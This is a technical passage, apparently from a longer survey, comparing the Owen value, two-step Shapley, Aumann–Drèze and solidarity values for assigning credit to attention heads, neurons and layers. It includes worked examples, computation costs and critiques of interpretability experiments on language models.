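He and colleagues weaken symmetry between groups and add a condition that keeps credits the same across certain games. The weakened symmetry condition requires two groups to receive equal totals only if every player in one depends completely on every player in the other. In that case, no member of either group adds anything unless all the other members of both are intact. The condition still gives a single head as much credit as a group of 12 when the network needs all 13 heads. Ignoring group size is hardest to defend in this case because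 the heads are interchangeable.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, leave out symmetry between groups when they justify using the Owen value to explain image classifiers. They also require every member of a group to receive zero if the group as a whole never changes the model's output, but the Owen value does not satisfy this condition. If one head raises performance by 1 and another head in its group cancels the increase, the group receives 0, but its members receive +1/2 and −1/2. A layer can therefore receive no credit while its heads receive large credits of opposite sign.

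### More than two levels

Eyal Winter extended the rule in 1989 to level structures, which are series of nested partitions. For example, one could group a network's neurons into MLP blocks, then group the MLP blocks and attention heads into layers. At each level, symmetry applies only between groups in the same larger group. The rule divides the dividend of each set of parts equally among the largest groups that contain any of those parts, then divides each group's share equally among its subgroups that contain any of them, and so on down to the smallest parts.

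Suppose an interaction with a dividend of 24 requires a head and two MLP neurons in one layer and a head in another. Each layer receives 12. In the first layer, the head and the MLP block receive 6 each, and the two neurons receive 3 each. The head in the other layer receives its layer's full 12. Without groups, each of the four parts would receive 6.

The credits add up at every level the hierarchy includes. If a researcher leaves out the MLP block and groups neurons directly into layers, the first layer's credit of 12 is split equally among the head and the two neurons. The neurons then receive 8 in total, whereas the MLP block received 6, so the gap between the block's credit and its neurons' total reappears.

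For a hierarchy in which every group splits in two, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a simple recursion. Let Q be the set of outside players that are already intact, and let T be a group that splits into T₁, which contains player i, and T₂. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁).

The two terms have equal weight because T₂ is equally likely to return after T₁ or before it. When the recursion reaches a group that does not split, its members share v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) equally. Starting with Q empty and T equal to the whole network gives player i's credit.

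In another example from Rashid and colleagues, players 1 to 4 form one group, divided into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and players 5 to 8 form another, divided into {5, 6}, {7} and {8}. Player 1's credit is the average of eight marginal contributions, one for each combination of the blocks {2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. The divisions among players 5 to 8 do not affect player 1's credit, because its calculation always includes or excludes those players together.

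This makes the Owen value more stable than the member sum when a unit is divided. In the network that needs a, b and c, dividing c into two necessary units lowers the member sum of a and b, but their Owen values stay the same as long as both new units remain in c's group. A researcher can therefore examine one layer in more detail without changing the credits in other layers, provided that the division into layers stays the same.

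### Hierarchies for images and timed events

Most machine-learning work with Owen values assigns credit to a model's inputs. SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley-based explanations, includes a partition method that applies the recursion to images and other inputs. For an image, the method starts with the whole picture and repeatedly halves rectangles along their longest side. Each split requires two new model evaluations, one with each half added to the existing context. The method stops when it reaches single pixels or a fixed limit on evaluations, and it divides the credit for any unsplit block equally among the block's pixels.

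Rashid and colleagues describe an adaptive version that splits the block with the highest credit at each step. This requires fewer evaluations when important pixels lie close together. But it could miss parts whose contributions cancel, since a block containing a strong positive part and a strong negative part may have a total credit near zero.

*ShapBPT* replaces the rectangles with regions built by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In one test, the model was an idealised function returning the proportion of an object's pixels still present. Each pixel adds a fixed amount to its output, so the pixel's exact Owen value is the same under every hierarchy, and any difference between hierarchies must come from stopping the splitting early. The colour-based regions gave better results than the rectangles when limited to 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, so they located the object with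 fewer splits.

The colour-based regions also did better on most measures with real image classifiers. On ResNet50, they were better at finding pixels whose removal reduced the model's output, but the rectangles were slightly better at finding pixels that restored it. Twenty people ranked four kinds of explanation for ResNet50's decisions, putting the colour-based version first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular version first in 6%. A preference for clearer outlines does not show which credits describe the model better. With a real classifier, the hierarchy can change the exact credits as well as the approximation error.

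Zhou and colleagues form regions by merging neighbouring segments that the classifier scores similarly. Their method overlapped the true outlines of objects more closely than ordinary SHAP did (0.34 against 0.28), but it agreed less closely with rectangular boxes drawn around the objects (0.47 against 0.61). Neither measure tests whether the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels, because a classifier can also use the background.

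Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, assign credit at two levels in models of timed events, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page. They calculate a Shapley value for each event and then divide it among the event's features, its timing and the node it came from. They note that ordinary Shapley values for these smaller parts need not add up to the event's credit, whereas Owen values do. Their method keeps both levels in one game by replacing missing events and features with averages.

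On synthetic data, the second level helped find a programming error. The model TGAT predicted absolute times even though its inputs contained only time differences, all equal to 1. One event had a high Shapley value, and the Owen values assigned most of it to the features of the event's source node, which were all zero. Sussek and Heindorf traced the effect to artificial events that the code inserted when a node had no neighbours. These events had a time of 0, so their time differences revealed the absolute time.

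Sussek and Heindorf also compared four explanation methods on several datasets and measures. Their feature-level method ranked better on average than their event-level method (1.58 versus 2.19). The comparison did not include ordinary Shapley values for features, so it is stronger evidence for using finer parts than for using the Owen value. Explaining a prediction at the event level took about 1.8 seconds, but dividing the credit of a single event took about 50 seconds, so the tests divided only the three highest-ranked events.

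### The cost for 32 layers of 32 heads

A language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so exact Shapley values for individual heads depend on all 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of them. Owen values with the heads grouped by layer need far fewer combinations, because each one includes all or none of the heads in every layer except at most one.

There are 32 choices for the partly intact layer, 2³² − 2 ways to keep some but not all of its heads, and 2³¹ ways to choose which of the other 31 layers to keep whole. Multiplying these and adding the 2³² combinations of whole layers gives just under 2⁶⁸ combinations with at most one partly intact layer.

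| Arrangement of the heads | Combinations to score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 separate heads | 2¹⁰²⁴, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 32 layers of 32 heads | just under 2⁶⁸, about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Ten levels, each group split in two | 699,052 |

Even at a million combinations per second, evaluating those in the second row would take more than nine million years. Adding more levels of grouping sharply reduces the number. Zhou and colleagues estimate 2¹², or 4,096, combinations for 50 features in two groups, each with five subgroups of five. A direct count of the distinct combinations for all 50 features gives 9,724, still far fewer than 2⁵⁰.

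The last row of the table is based on the number of scores the two-way recursion requires. Splitting a group in a given context requires two new scores and produces four new cases, since each half is considered with the other half present and with it absent. A complete tree with d levels of splits therefore requires 2(4ᵈ − 1)/3 scores, plus those of the empty and whole network. This is roughly two-thirds of the square of the number of parts. Exact calculation becomes feasible for 1,024 heads, but only if eight levels of groups, such as pairs of neighbouring layers, are added to the existing levels of heads, layers and the whole network. Each added level can change the credits.

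*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) also uses a hierarchy to save computation. It splits a model's response into nested spans of text according to grammar, then uses Owen values to divide the reward among them with fewer queries to the reward model.

Sampling avoids the need for extra levels. A researcher can put the layers in random order, put the heads within each layer in random order, and restore the heads one by one. Each order requires 1,024 new scores and gives one marginal contribution for every head, so a thousand orders require about a million scores. The average of a head's marginal contributions estimates its Owen value without systematic error. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

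Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove this rate for Owen values of a model's inputs in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*. At each step, their method draws a set of groups, a subset of one group's members and an example to supply the missing inputs. Drawing the example at the same time avoids averaging every combination over a whole dataset. In an ablation experiment with resampling, a researcher could draw the replacement prompt in the same way and use it both before and after restoring a head.

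Sussek and Heindorf's method suits a researcher who wants to examine only a few groups. They sample 550 combinations of the other events and test each chosen subset of one event's features in all of them. The average gain for a subset estimates its score in the internal game, and a second Shapley calculation divides the event's credit among its features. Using the same combinations for every subset makes the subsets easier to compare. But if the event's credit and its features' credits come from separate samples, the features' credits may sum to slightly more or less than the event's, because only exact Owen values are certain to add up.

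### Different hierarchies, different credits

Within one hierarchy, the Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's credit, but a part's credit can still differ between hierarchies. In the example, b's credit rises from 18 to 24 when a₁ and a₂ form a group, even though b is on its own in both cases. The table shows every possible grouping of the three heads.

| Groups | a₁ | a₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
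| {a₁}, {a₂}, {b} | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| {a₁, a₂}, {b} | 27 | 9 | 24 |
| {a₁, b}, {a₂} | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| {a₂, b}, {a₁} | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| {a₁, a₂, b} | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Head b ranks above a₂ in four rows and below it in the third row. Every row is efficient, and the credits of each group's members add up to the group's credit, so agreement between levels gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because a new partition creates a new game among the groups. But the underlying performance scores are the same throughout this table, so a change in a head's credit is not evidence that its function has changed.

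### Methods that divide credit inside a network

No study appears to have calculated Owen values for a network's heads, neurons or layers. Recent work on internal components still uses ordinary Shapley values. For example, *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on extreme compression of language models, estimates Shapley values for layers by degrading the layers one at a time in random orders.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates dividends for attention heads from the entropy of their attention patterns instead of the model's performance. For pruning, it gives each head its own dividend plus half of the dividend of each pair it belongs to. This formula leaves out interactions among three or more heads, so Owen values calculated from the same dividends would be the same however the heads were grouped.

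*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) comes closer to an Owen value by dividing credit among the units of one layer. It bases its scores on networks ranging from one without that layer to the complete network, with all other layers intact. An Owen value would also include cases where some of the other layers are absent.

In the three-head example, a₁ receives 42 and a₂ receives 18 if b is always intact, but they receive 12 and 0 if b is always absent. The Owen value averages the two cases, which gives 27 and 9. If a researcher always kept the other group intact, A would receive 60 and b 48, a total of 108 in a network whose performance is only 60.

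*Circuit Fingerprints* comes closest to using an Owen value inside a transformer, by dividing a head's credit among its query, key and value channels. The method takes each channel from either a normal prompt or a corrupted one and runs the head with all eight combinations. It scores each combination by how closely the head's output aligns with a direction that separates the right answer from a wrong one, then calculates the channels' Shapley values from the eight scores.

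In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name, these credits varied with the head's role. The query channel had the largest share of the credit in heads that copy the right name to the output, while the key channel had the largest share in heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. *Circuit Fingerprints* then uses the three shares as weights when estimating how much each earlier component contributes to a head.

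To obtain Owen values with heads as groups, a researcher would also vary which other heads receive normal signals and measure the performance of the whole model instead of one head's score. Each head's three credits would then add up to its Shapley value among all the heads. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, testing eight channel combinations with each of 550 random sets of other heads per head would take 633,600 runs for each prompt.

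## Two-step Shapley values and other ways to share credit inside a group

Rules other than the Owen value can also make a group's credit equal the sum of its members' credits. Any rule does this if it gives each group its merged credit and then divides exactly that amount among the members. How the rule divides that amount determines whether a component that does nothing can still receive credit.

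Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, splits a group's merged credit into two parts. The first is v(A), the score of group A with everything outside it ablated. The second is the surplus, the merged credit minus v(A). Members divide v(A) by the Shapley value and the surplus equally:

two-step credit of i = φᵢ(A) + [ merged credit of A − v(A) ] / |A|,

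where φᵢ(A) is i's Shapley value in the game that A's members play alone.

The Owen value also has two stages, so it is easy to confuse with the two-step Shapley value. *Two-step values for games with two-level communication structure* builds a separate family of rules from each procedure. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) reviews both as ways to credit a model's input features. It finds that grouping dependent features can make credits more stable if the members' credits add up to the credit the group gets when merged into one feature. Both values meet that condition, so the finding gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

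In the three-head example used for the Owen value, a₁ and a₂ form group A and b is on its own. The nonzero dividends are d(a₁) = 12, d(a₁b) = 12 and d(a₁a₂b) = 36. With b ablated, a₁ scores 12 with or without a₂, so the Shapley values within A are 12 and 0. A's merged credit is 36, and the surplus of 24 is split equally between a₁ and a₂. The two-step credits are 24 for a₁, 12 for a₂ and 24 for b, compared with Owen values of 27, 9 and 24.

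The Owen value and the two-step value treat interactions inside a single group identically and differ only when an interaction involves several groups. The Owen value divides A's share of the dividend among the members of A that take part in the interaction, while the two-step value divides it among all the members of A. A's share of the two interactions with b is 6 + 18 = 24. The Owen value gives all of the 6 to a₁, but the two-step value gives half of it to a₂.

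Kamijo also derives the rule from orders that restore each group's members consecutively. Every member except the last in its group receives what it would add with everything outside the group ablated. The last receives the rest of the group's contribution. In three of the four possible orders, the credits match those averaged to get the Owen value. They differ in the order b, a₁, a₂, where restoring a₁ raises the score from 0 to 24, but a₁ receives only the 12 it would add without b. Head a₂ then receives 48, although restoring it adds only 36. This moves 12 from a₁ to a₂ in one of the four orders, which accounts for the difference of 3 between the rules.

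The Aumann–Drèze value, which Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze introduced in 1974, leaves out the surplus. Each member receives only its Shapley value in its own group's game, so the credits are 12, 0 and 0. They add up to 12 in a network that scores 60, because the rule ignores every interaction between groups. The rule suits games in which the groups operate separately. In a network, it measures what a component would contribute if only its own group were intact.

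### Which scores each rule uses

The two-step Shapley, Owen and Aumann–Drèze values are each the Shapley value of an internal game among the group's members, and these games differ only in the scores they assign to subsets of the group. Kamijo (2007), in *A collective value*, writes the first two in this form, and Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga place the Aumann–Drèze value in the same family as the Owen value.

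| Rule | Score of a₁ | Score of a₂ | Score of a₁ and a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Drèze | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Two-step | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Owen | 18 | 0 | 36 |

The two-step value scores part of a group with all outsiders ablated, as Aumann and Drèze do, but scores the whole group by its merged credit, as Owen does. It therefore never uses the score of part of one group together with another group. In the example, it does not use the scores of a₁ with b or of a₂ with b.

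Those scores can affect how the group's credit is divided. Suppose the interaction worth 12 is between a₂ and b instead of a₁ and b, and everything else stays the same. The two-step credits for a₁, a₂ and b are still 24, 12 and 24. The Owen values for a₁ and a₂ change from 27 and 9 to 21 and 15, because a₂ is now the head that interacts with b.

Ignoring these scores greatly reduces the computation needed for the two-step value. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* estimates that an exact Owen value requires on the order of 2^(|A| + m) scores, where m is the number of groups. The two-step value requires only about 2^|A| + 2^m. For 32 layers of 32 heads, calculating every head's two-step credit takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ scores, compared with about 3 × 10²⁰ for the Owen values. At a million scores per second, the two-step credits would take 39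 hours.

Kamijo interprets the missing scores as a restriction on cooperation: members of a group can work with outsiders only if every member of the group gives permission. Under this restriction, a₁ and b would together score 12, the sum of their separate scores. They score 24 when measured by ablation, so the restriction does not describe this network. A layer with one neuron ablated usually still interacts with the other layers.

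The two-step value is a weighted Shapley value of the restricted game, in which each member's weight is one divided by the size of its group. Kamijo concedes that this choice of weights "does not seem to have much justification". The ordinary Shapley value of the restricted game is Kamijo's collective value, which amounts to weighting the groups by size in the first step. In the example it gives 28, 16 and 16.

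### The dead-neuron test

A dead neuron outputs zero on every input, so zeroing its output changes nothing and it is a null player. If the three components in the example are neurons and we remove the three-way interaction, we are left with d(a₁) = 12 and d(a₁b) = 12, and neuron a₂ has no effect in any combination.

Group A's merged credit is 12 + 6 = 18, and it scores 12 alone, so its surplus is 6. The two-step value gives half of this surplus to each member, so the credits are 15 for a₁, 3 for a₂ and 6 for b. The Owen value gives 18, 0 and 6. Under the two-step value, the dead neuron a₂ gets its credit of 3 entirely from the interaction between a₁ and b.

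The credit also depends on how the neurons are grouped. It is 3 if a₂ shares a group with either a₁ or b, but 0 if a₂ is alone or if all three neurons form one group. A single group of all three has no outsiders, so there is no surplus to share.

Adding more dead neurons to A reduces the live neuron's share. If the group contains a₁ and 99 dead neurons, its merged credit is still 18, but a₁ receives only 12.06. The dead neurons receive 0.06 each, or 5.94 in total, which is 99% of the surplus.

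A small undeserved credit can affect pruning decisions. Suppose the network with one dead neuron also contains a neuron c, which forms its own group and always adds 2 to performance. Neuron c receives a credit of 2, while the dead neuron, a₂, receives 3. Removing the neuron with the lowest credit would therefore remove c and lower performance by 2, even though a₂ could be removed without lowering performance.

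A dead neuron can also receive negative credit. Suppose a network works if either of two neurons, a and b, is intact, and a shares a group with a dead neuron. The group scores 1 alone, but its merged credit is 1/2, so its surplus is −1/2. The two-step value splits this surplus equally, giving 3/4 to a and −1/4 to the dead neuron, as if the dead neuron did harm. Kamijo notes that surpluses are never negative in superadditive games, where separate coalitions never lose by combining their scores. This game is not superadditive because a and b are redundant, so they score 1 together even though each scores 1 alone.

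The problem is worse for layers that work only in series. If a layer scores 0 whenever all the other layers are ablated, every subset of its neurons scores 0 in the layer's own game. The first term of the two-step value is then zero, and the rule divides the layer's merged credit equally among its neurons, regardless of what each one does. If the second layer of the three-unit network, which contains y and z, gains a dead neuron w, the two-step value gives 1/6 to each of y, z and w. The Owen value gives 1/4 each to y and z and nothing to w.

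In a transformer, the residual stream can carry a layer's output past ablated layers, so a layer may have some effect even when it is the only active layer. But the two-step and Aumann–Drèze values both depend on combinations with a single active layer, and *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* leaves out such combinations as distorting.

### Kamijo's axioms

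The two-step value gives credit to a dead neuron by design. Kamijo proves that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms. The Owen value also satisfies three of them: efficiency, additivity, and equal totals for groups with the same effect in every combination of groups. The other two differ from the Owen value's axioms in who must receive nothing and which members must receive the same amount.

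The table compares them with the axioms for the Owen value and for a simpler rule that divides a group's whole merged credit equally among its members. Kamijo also characterises this simpler rule.

| Rule | Condition for zero credit | Condition for equal credit within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | The player never changes performance | The two players have the same effect in every combination of players |
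| Two-step | The player never changes performance, and its group adds a fixed amount to any combination of other groups | The two players have the same effect in every combination of their group's members |
| Equal division | The group as a whole never changes performance, so its total credit is zero | Always |

Kamijo calls the two-step conditions Coalitional Null Player and Internal Equity. Coalitional Null Player is weaker than the usual null player condition. It does not apply to a₂ in the dead-neuron example because group A's contribution changes from 12 without b to 24 with b. Internal Equity is stronger than the Owen value's symmetry within groups because it compares a group's members only when all outsiders are ablated. If success requires players 1 and 2, and player 2 shares a group with a null player 3, then players 2 and 3 both score 0 within their group, so Internal Equity requires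 equal credit for them even though only player 2 can help player 1.

Because of additivity, the uniqueness proof can consider one interaction at a time. Efficiency and symmetry between groups require the interaction's dividend to be split equally among the groups that take part. If several groups take part, no group achieves anything alone, so all members of a group are interchangeable in that group's own game, and Internal Equity requires them to receive equal shares. If the interaction lies inside one group, that group adds the same amount whichever other groups are present. Coalitional Null Player then requires that members who take no part receive nothing, and Internal Equity requires that the rest share the dividend equally.

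Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, derive the same rule from a different set of conditions. They require all members of a group to gain or lose the same amount when a player outside the group enters or leaves the game. They also require a group that never changes performance to receive a total of zero, and the credits to be the same when everyone belongs to one group as when everyone is separate. The two-step value is the only rule that satisfies these conditions together with efficiency, additivity and symmetry between groups.

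### Sharing among people and among components

Kamijo argues for equal sharing because groups often act as systems of mutual aid, even if they formed for another purpose. Kamijo cites organisations that help members through illness, crime or debt, and profit sharing in firms, which encourages workers to help and monitor one another. In the rule's second step, the members agree to treat the surplus as something the group won by bargaining together.

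Calvo and Gutiérrez compare the group to a married couple who promised to stay together "for better or for worse". If outside events change the couple's wealth, they should share the change equally. A child who contributes nothing to the family's income can still be entitled to a share of it. On this view, a group that has accepted a null player should treat it like any other member.

These arguments concern obligations and incentives, which do not apply to neurons. The researcher chooses the groups, so placing a dead neuron in a layer's group does not reflect any agreement to share credit with it. The researcher also calculates the credit after training, so it cannot give the neurons an incentive to cooperate.

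Calvo and Gutiérrez show that whenever a group has a positive surplus, its other members gain by expelling a null player, so the arrangement may not last even among people. In a neural network, the researcher draws the group boundaries, and moving a₂ into a group of its own raises a₁'s credit from 15 to 18, although a₁ functions exactly as before.

Equal division is easier to defend when nobody has measured how the parts of a group work with parts outside it. The researcher then knows the group's surplus but not which members contributed it, and equal shares favour no member. But this is also a reason to report the surplus undivided, as the group's credit. For A in the original example, the report would list 12 for a₁, 0 for a₂ and 24 for the group's work with b. This keeps all the information in the two-step credits and does not suggest that a₂ contributed 12.

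### Removing an outsider

The rules also give different results when a component outside the group is removed. Removing b from the original example leaves the two remaining heads with credit only for what they can achieve alone.

| Rule | Credit of a₁, with b and without | Credit of a₂, with b and without | Loss of a₁ and of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Drèze | 12, then 12 | 0, then 0 | 0 and 0 |
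| Two-step | 24, then 12 | 12, then 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Owen | 27, then 12 | 9, then 0 | 15 and 9 |

The Aumann–Drèze value never changes because it doesn't use b. Under the two-step value, outsiders affect only the surplus, so removing them changes every member's credit equally. Under the Owen value, a₁'s credit falls more because a₁ interacts with b whether or not a₂ is present.

Outsiders can change the division inside a group even when they leave its total unchanged. Calvo and Gutiérrez show this with a glove game in which players hold fractions of left and right gloves and a coalition's score is the number of pairs it can make. Setting the small quantity in their example to 0.1 gives the following holdings:

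- Player 1 has 0.9 of a left glove.
- Player 2 has 0.9 of a right glove.
- Player 3 has 0.1 of each.
- Player 4, who joins later, has 0.1 of a left glove.

Players 1 and 2 form a group, and each other player is a group of one. Before player 4 joins, both rules give players 1 and 2 0.45 each. When player 4 joins, it adds nothing to any combination of whole groups, so it receives 0 and the pair's total remains 0.9. The two-step credits do not change, but the Owen values become 0.425 for player 1 and 0.475 for player 2.

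The shift occurs because player 2 could now make some pairs with player 4 if player 1 were absent. Player 2's score in the internal game rises from 0 to 0.05, while player 1's stays at 0. Calvo and Gutiérrez see this redistribution as a failure of solidarity. For someone studying a network, it is useful evidence that an outside component can partly replace one member of a group but not the other, a difference the two-step value hides.

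### Solidarity values

Other rules keep the credit each group gets when merged into one player, but share more of it with members that contribute little. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, object that the two-step value can treat a null player, which contributes nothing, the same as a productive one. They use Owen's internal game, in which subsets of a group still work with outsiders, and replace only the final Shapley calculation.

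Instead they use the solidarity value, which Yves Sprumont introduced in 1990 and Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik later characterised. It keeps the Shapley weights but replaces a player's marginal contribution to each coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. A null player can therefore receive credit from its partners' contributions, but usually less than the partners receive.

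In Owen's internal game for the original example, a₁ adds 36 if it joins last and a₂ adds 18 if it joins last, for an average of 27. Each head receives half of the score it gets alone plus half of this average, which gives 9 + 13.5 = 22.5 for a₁ and 0 + 13.5 = 13.5 for a₂.

For the solidarity value, Nowak and Radzik keep efficiency, additivity and symmetry but replace the null player condition. Their new condition requires a player to receive zero only if the members' average marginal contribution is zero in every coalition that contains the player. Calvo and Gutiérrez make the corresponding change to the axioms for the Owen value.

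The Owen and Shapley-solidarity values also differ in how credit changes when a member of a group leaves the game. Under the Owen value, for any two members of a group, the first loses as much credit when the second leaves as the second loses when the first leaves. Under the Shapley-solidarity value, all members of a group lose the same amount on average if each is equally likely to leave, where a member that leaves loses all its credit.

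The solidarity value can also replace the Shapley value in the first term of Kamijo's rule. Within A alone, a₁ would then receive 9 and a₂ 3, and each would still get an equal share of the surplus. The table compares this variant with the other rules on both versions of the example, listing credits in the order a₁, a₂, b.

| Rule | Original example | With a₂ dead |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, separate players | 30, 12, 18 | 18, 0, 6 |
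| Owen value | 27, 9, 24 | 18, 0, 6 |
| Aumann–Drèze value | 12, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 24, 12, 24 | 15, 3, 6 |
| Two-step rule with the solidarity value | 21, 15, 24 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Shapley-solidarity value | 22.5, 13.5, 24 | 13.5, 4.5, 6 |
| Equal division of merged credit | 18, 18, 24 | 9, 9, 6 |
| Collective value (size weights) | 28, 16, 16 | 16, 4, 4 |

The Shapley-solidarity value gives the dead neuron 4.5, while the two-step value gives it 3. The two-step value shares only the group's surplus, but the Shapley-solidarity value also redistributes what a member can achieve alone, and a₁ can achieve 12. The order is reversed in Calvo and Gutiérrez's example, where success requires players 1 and 2, and the null player 3 shares a group with player 2. Player 3 receives 1/8 under the Shapley-solidarity value and 1/4 under the two-step value, because the surplus in that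 game is everything the group receives, so the two-step value shares all of it.

Of the rules in the table, only the Owen value both gives a dead neuron zero credit and makes the members' credits add up to their group's ordinary merged credit. The Shapley value and the Aumann–Drèze value also give a dead neuron zero credit, but in the original example their totals for group A are 42 and 12, respectively, instead of 36.

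## What experiments on neurons, heads and layers have found

Few experiments on trained networks measure credit the way these rules require. Many studies instead ablate one component or group at a time, or use gradients to estimate an ablation's effect without performing it. A discrepancy between a group's score and its members' scores means something different for each kind of score.

### Single neurons and groups of 100

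Mishra's comparison, which found opposite signs in 90% of groups, used single-ablation effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 250,880 MLP neurons, 8,960 in each layer. Mishra ablated groups of various sizes and measured how much the model's loss rose on its own written reasoning about school maths problems. The loss rises when the model gives the next piece of text a lower probability.

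The effects of single neurons were too small to measure. The median change was 0.000024, below the measurement floor of 0.0001 that Mishra set using sham changes no larger than a rounding error. Mishra also scored neurons and groups on each half of the data and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Neurons per group | Split-half correlation |
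|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups the correlation stayed above 0.8. The negative correlation for groups of three has no obvious interpretation and suggests that the correlations are noisy, but the rise between groups of 30 and groups of 100 is large. The typical group effect also crosses the measurement floor at about 100 neurons.

Neuron scores can identify an important group of neurons even if the correlation across all neurons is poor and most can't be ranked reliably. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by between 0.007 and 0.085.

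Attention heads are large enough to measure individually. Mishra scored each head by replacing its output with its average output and recording the rise in loss, which is again a single-ablation effect. The results depended heavily on which text the loss covered. Loss on the final answer is close to zero because the model can usually copy the answer from the written reasoning. When Mishra pruned 40 of the 336 heads using scores for the final answer, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than when the scores covered the reasoning. In a preliminary test, ablating one head cut accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, but Mishra draws no conclusion because the comparison included only three random heads.

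### Whether measurement error could reverse the sign

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of its members' individual effects. The sums were negative for all 50 groups, which suggests that removing the neurons would lower the loss, but ablating the whole group raised the loss for 45 of them. The median group effect was 0.105 times the size of the corresponding sum. Mishra attributes the disagreement to cancellation among the neurons, but if the individual effects had cancelled, their sums would have been close to zero, not typically much larger than the group effects.

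Adding up 100 measurements below the floor also adds up their errors. If each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.0001, the errors partly cancel, and the sum has a typical error of √100 × 0.0001 = 0.001. That is large compared with the sum of 100 effects of median size, which is at most 0.0024. Random errors could therefore reverse the sign of some sums, but in both directions. If the true sums were near zero, the chance of getting 50 negative ones would be about one in 10¹⁵.

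An error shared by all the measurements would explain the pattern better. Each effect is the loss with something ablated minus the loss of the intact model. If rounding made the intact model's loss 0.00002 too high, every effect would be 0.00002 too low. That is only a fifth of the measurement floor, but the sum of 100 effects would be 0.002 too low, while the group effect, which is a single measurement, would be only 0.00002 too low. The sums would tend to be negative and the group effects would keep their sign. Such an error is plausible because Mishra ran the model in a low-precision number format. Adding up 100 sham changes for each group would test for it.

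It is also unclear how the individual effects were measured. Mishra describes them as effects of ablation, but names attribution patching as the method for scoring neurons. Attribution patching estimates an effect by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that activation. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.65 with those from real ablations, too low to pass Mishra's own check.

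If the individual effects came from attribution patching, a disagreement between their sum and the measured effect of ablating the group would be weaker evidence of interactions. Gradient estimates are additive, so the sum over 100 neurons is the gradient estimate for the group. Ablation is a large change, and the gradient can mispredict its effect even when the neurons don't interact.

An error in one baseline has less effect on Shapley values estimated from sampled orders. Parts are restored one at a time, and each new score is the "after" for one part and the "before" for the next, so an error that raises one part's contribution lowers the next part's by the same amount. It would still take a great many orders to distinguish each neuron's credit from noise.

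In a small network, credit can be measured for single neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with 200 neurons in one hidden layer, then estimated each neuron's Shapley value by setting activations to zero. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest credit reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%. The size of the smallest parts whose credit can be measured therefore depends on the network's size, and perhaps also on how much training has concentrated the network's functions in fewer neurons.

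### Circuits of blocks and circuits of neurons

A circuit is a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits at two levels of detail in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. At the coarser level, the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. The finer level divided the MLP blocks into neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208 per model, and left out the attention heads. The six tasks were addition, logical expressions, choosing the right name in a sentence, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

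Li and Subramani chose the circuits with gradient estimates. Their main method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between a normal prompt and an altered one that calls for a different answer. For each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. Neither the gradient scores nor the results of this group ablation are Shapley values.

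The table gives the reuse and specificity of these circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's top parts that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's is.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean specificity, zero ablation | 0.7 | 29.4 |
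| Mean specificity, mean ablation | 1.6 | 36.1 |

The same heads and blocks recur across the prompts of a task, but removing one task's circuit harms other tasks just as much. When the parts are neurons, they vary from prompt to prompt, but removing the few that recur mainly harms the task they were found on. This contrast also holds under a different method of ablation. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages over altered prompts instead of zeroing them, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons.

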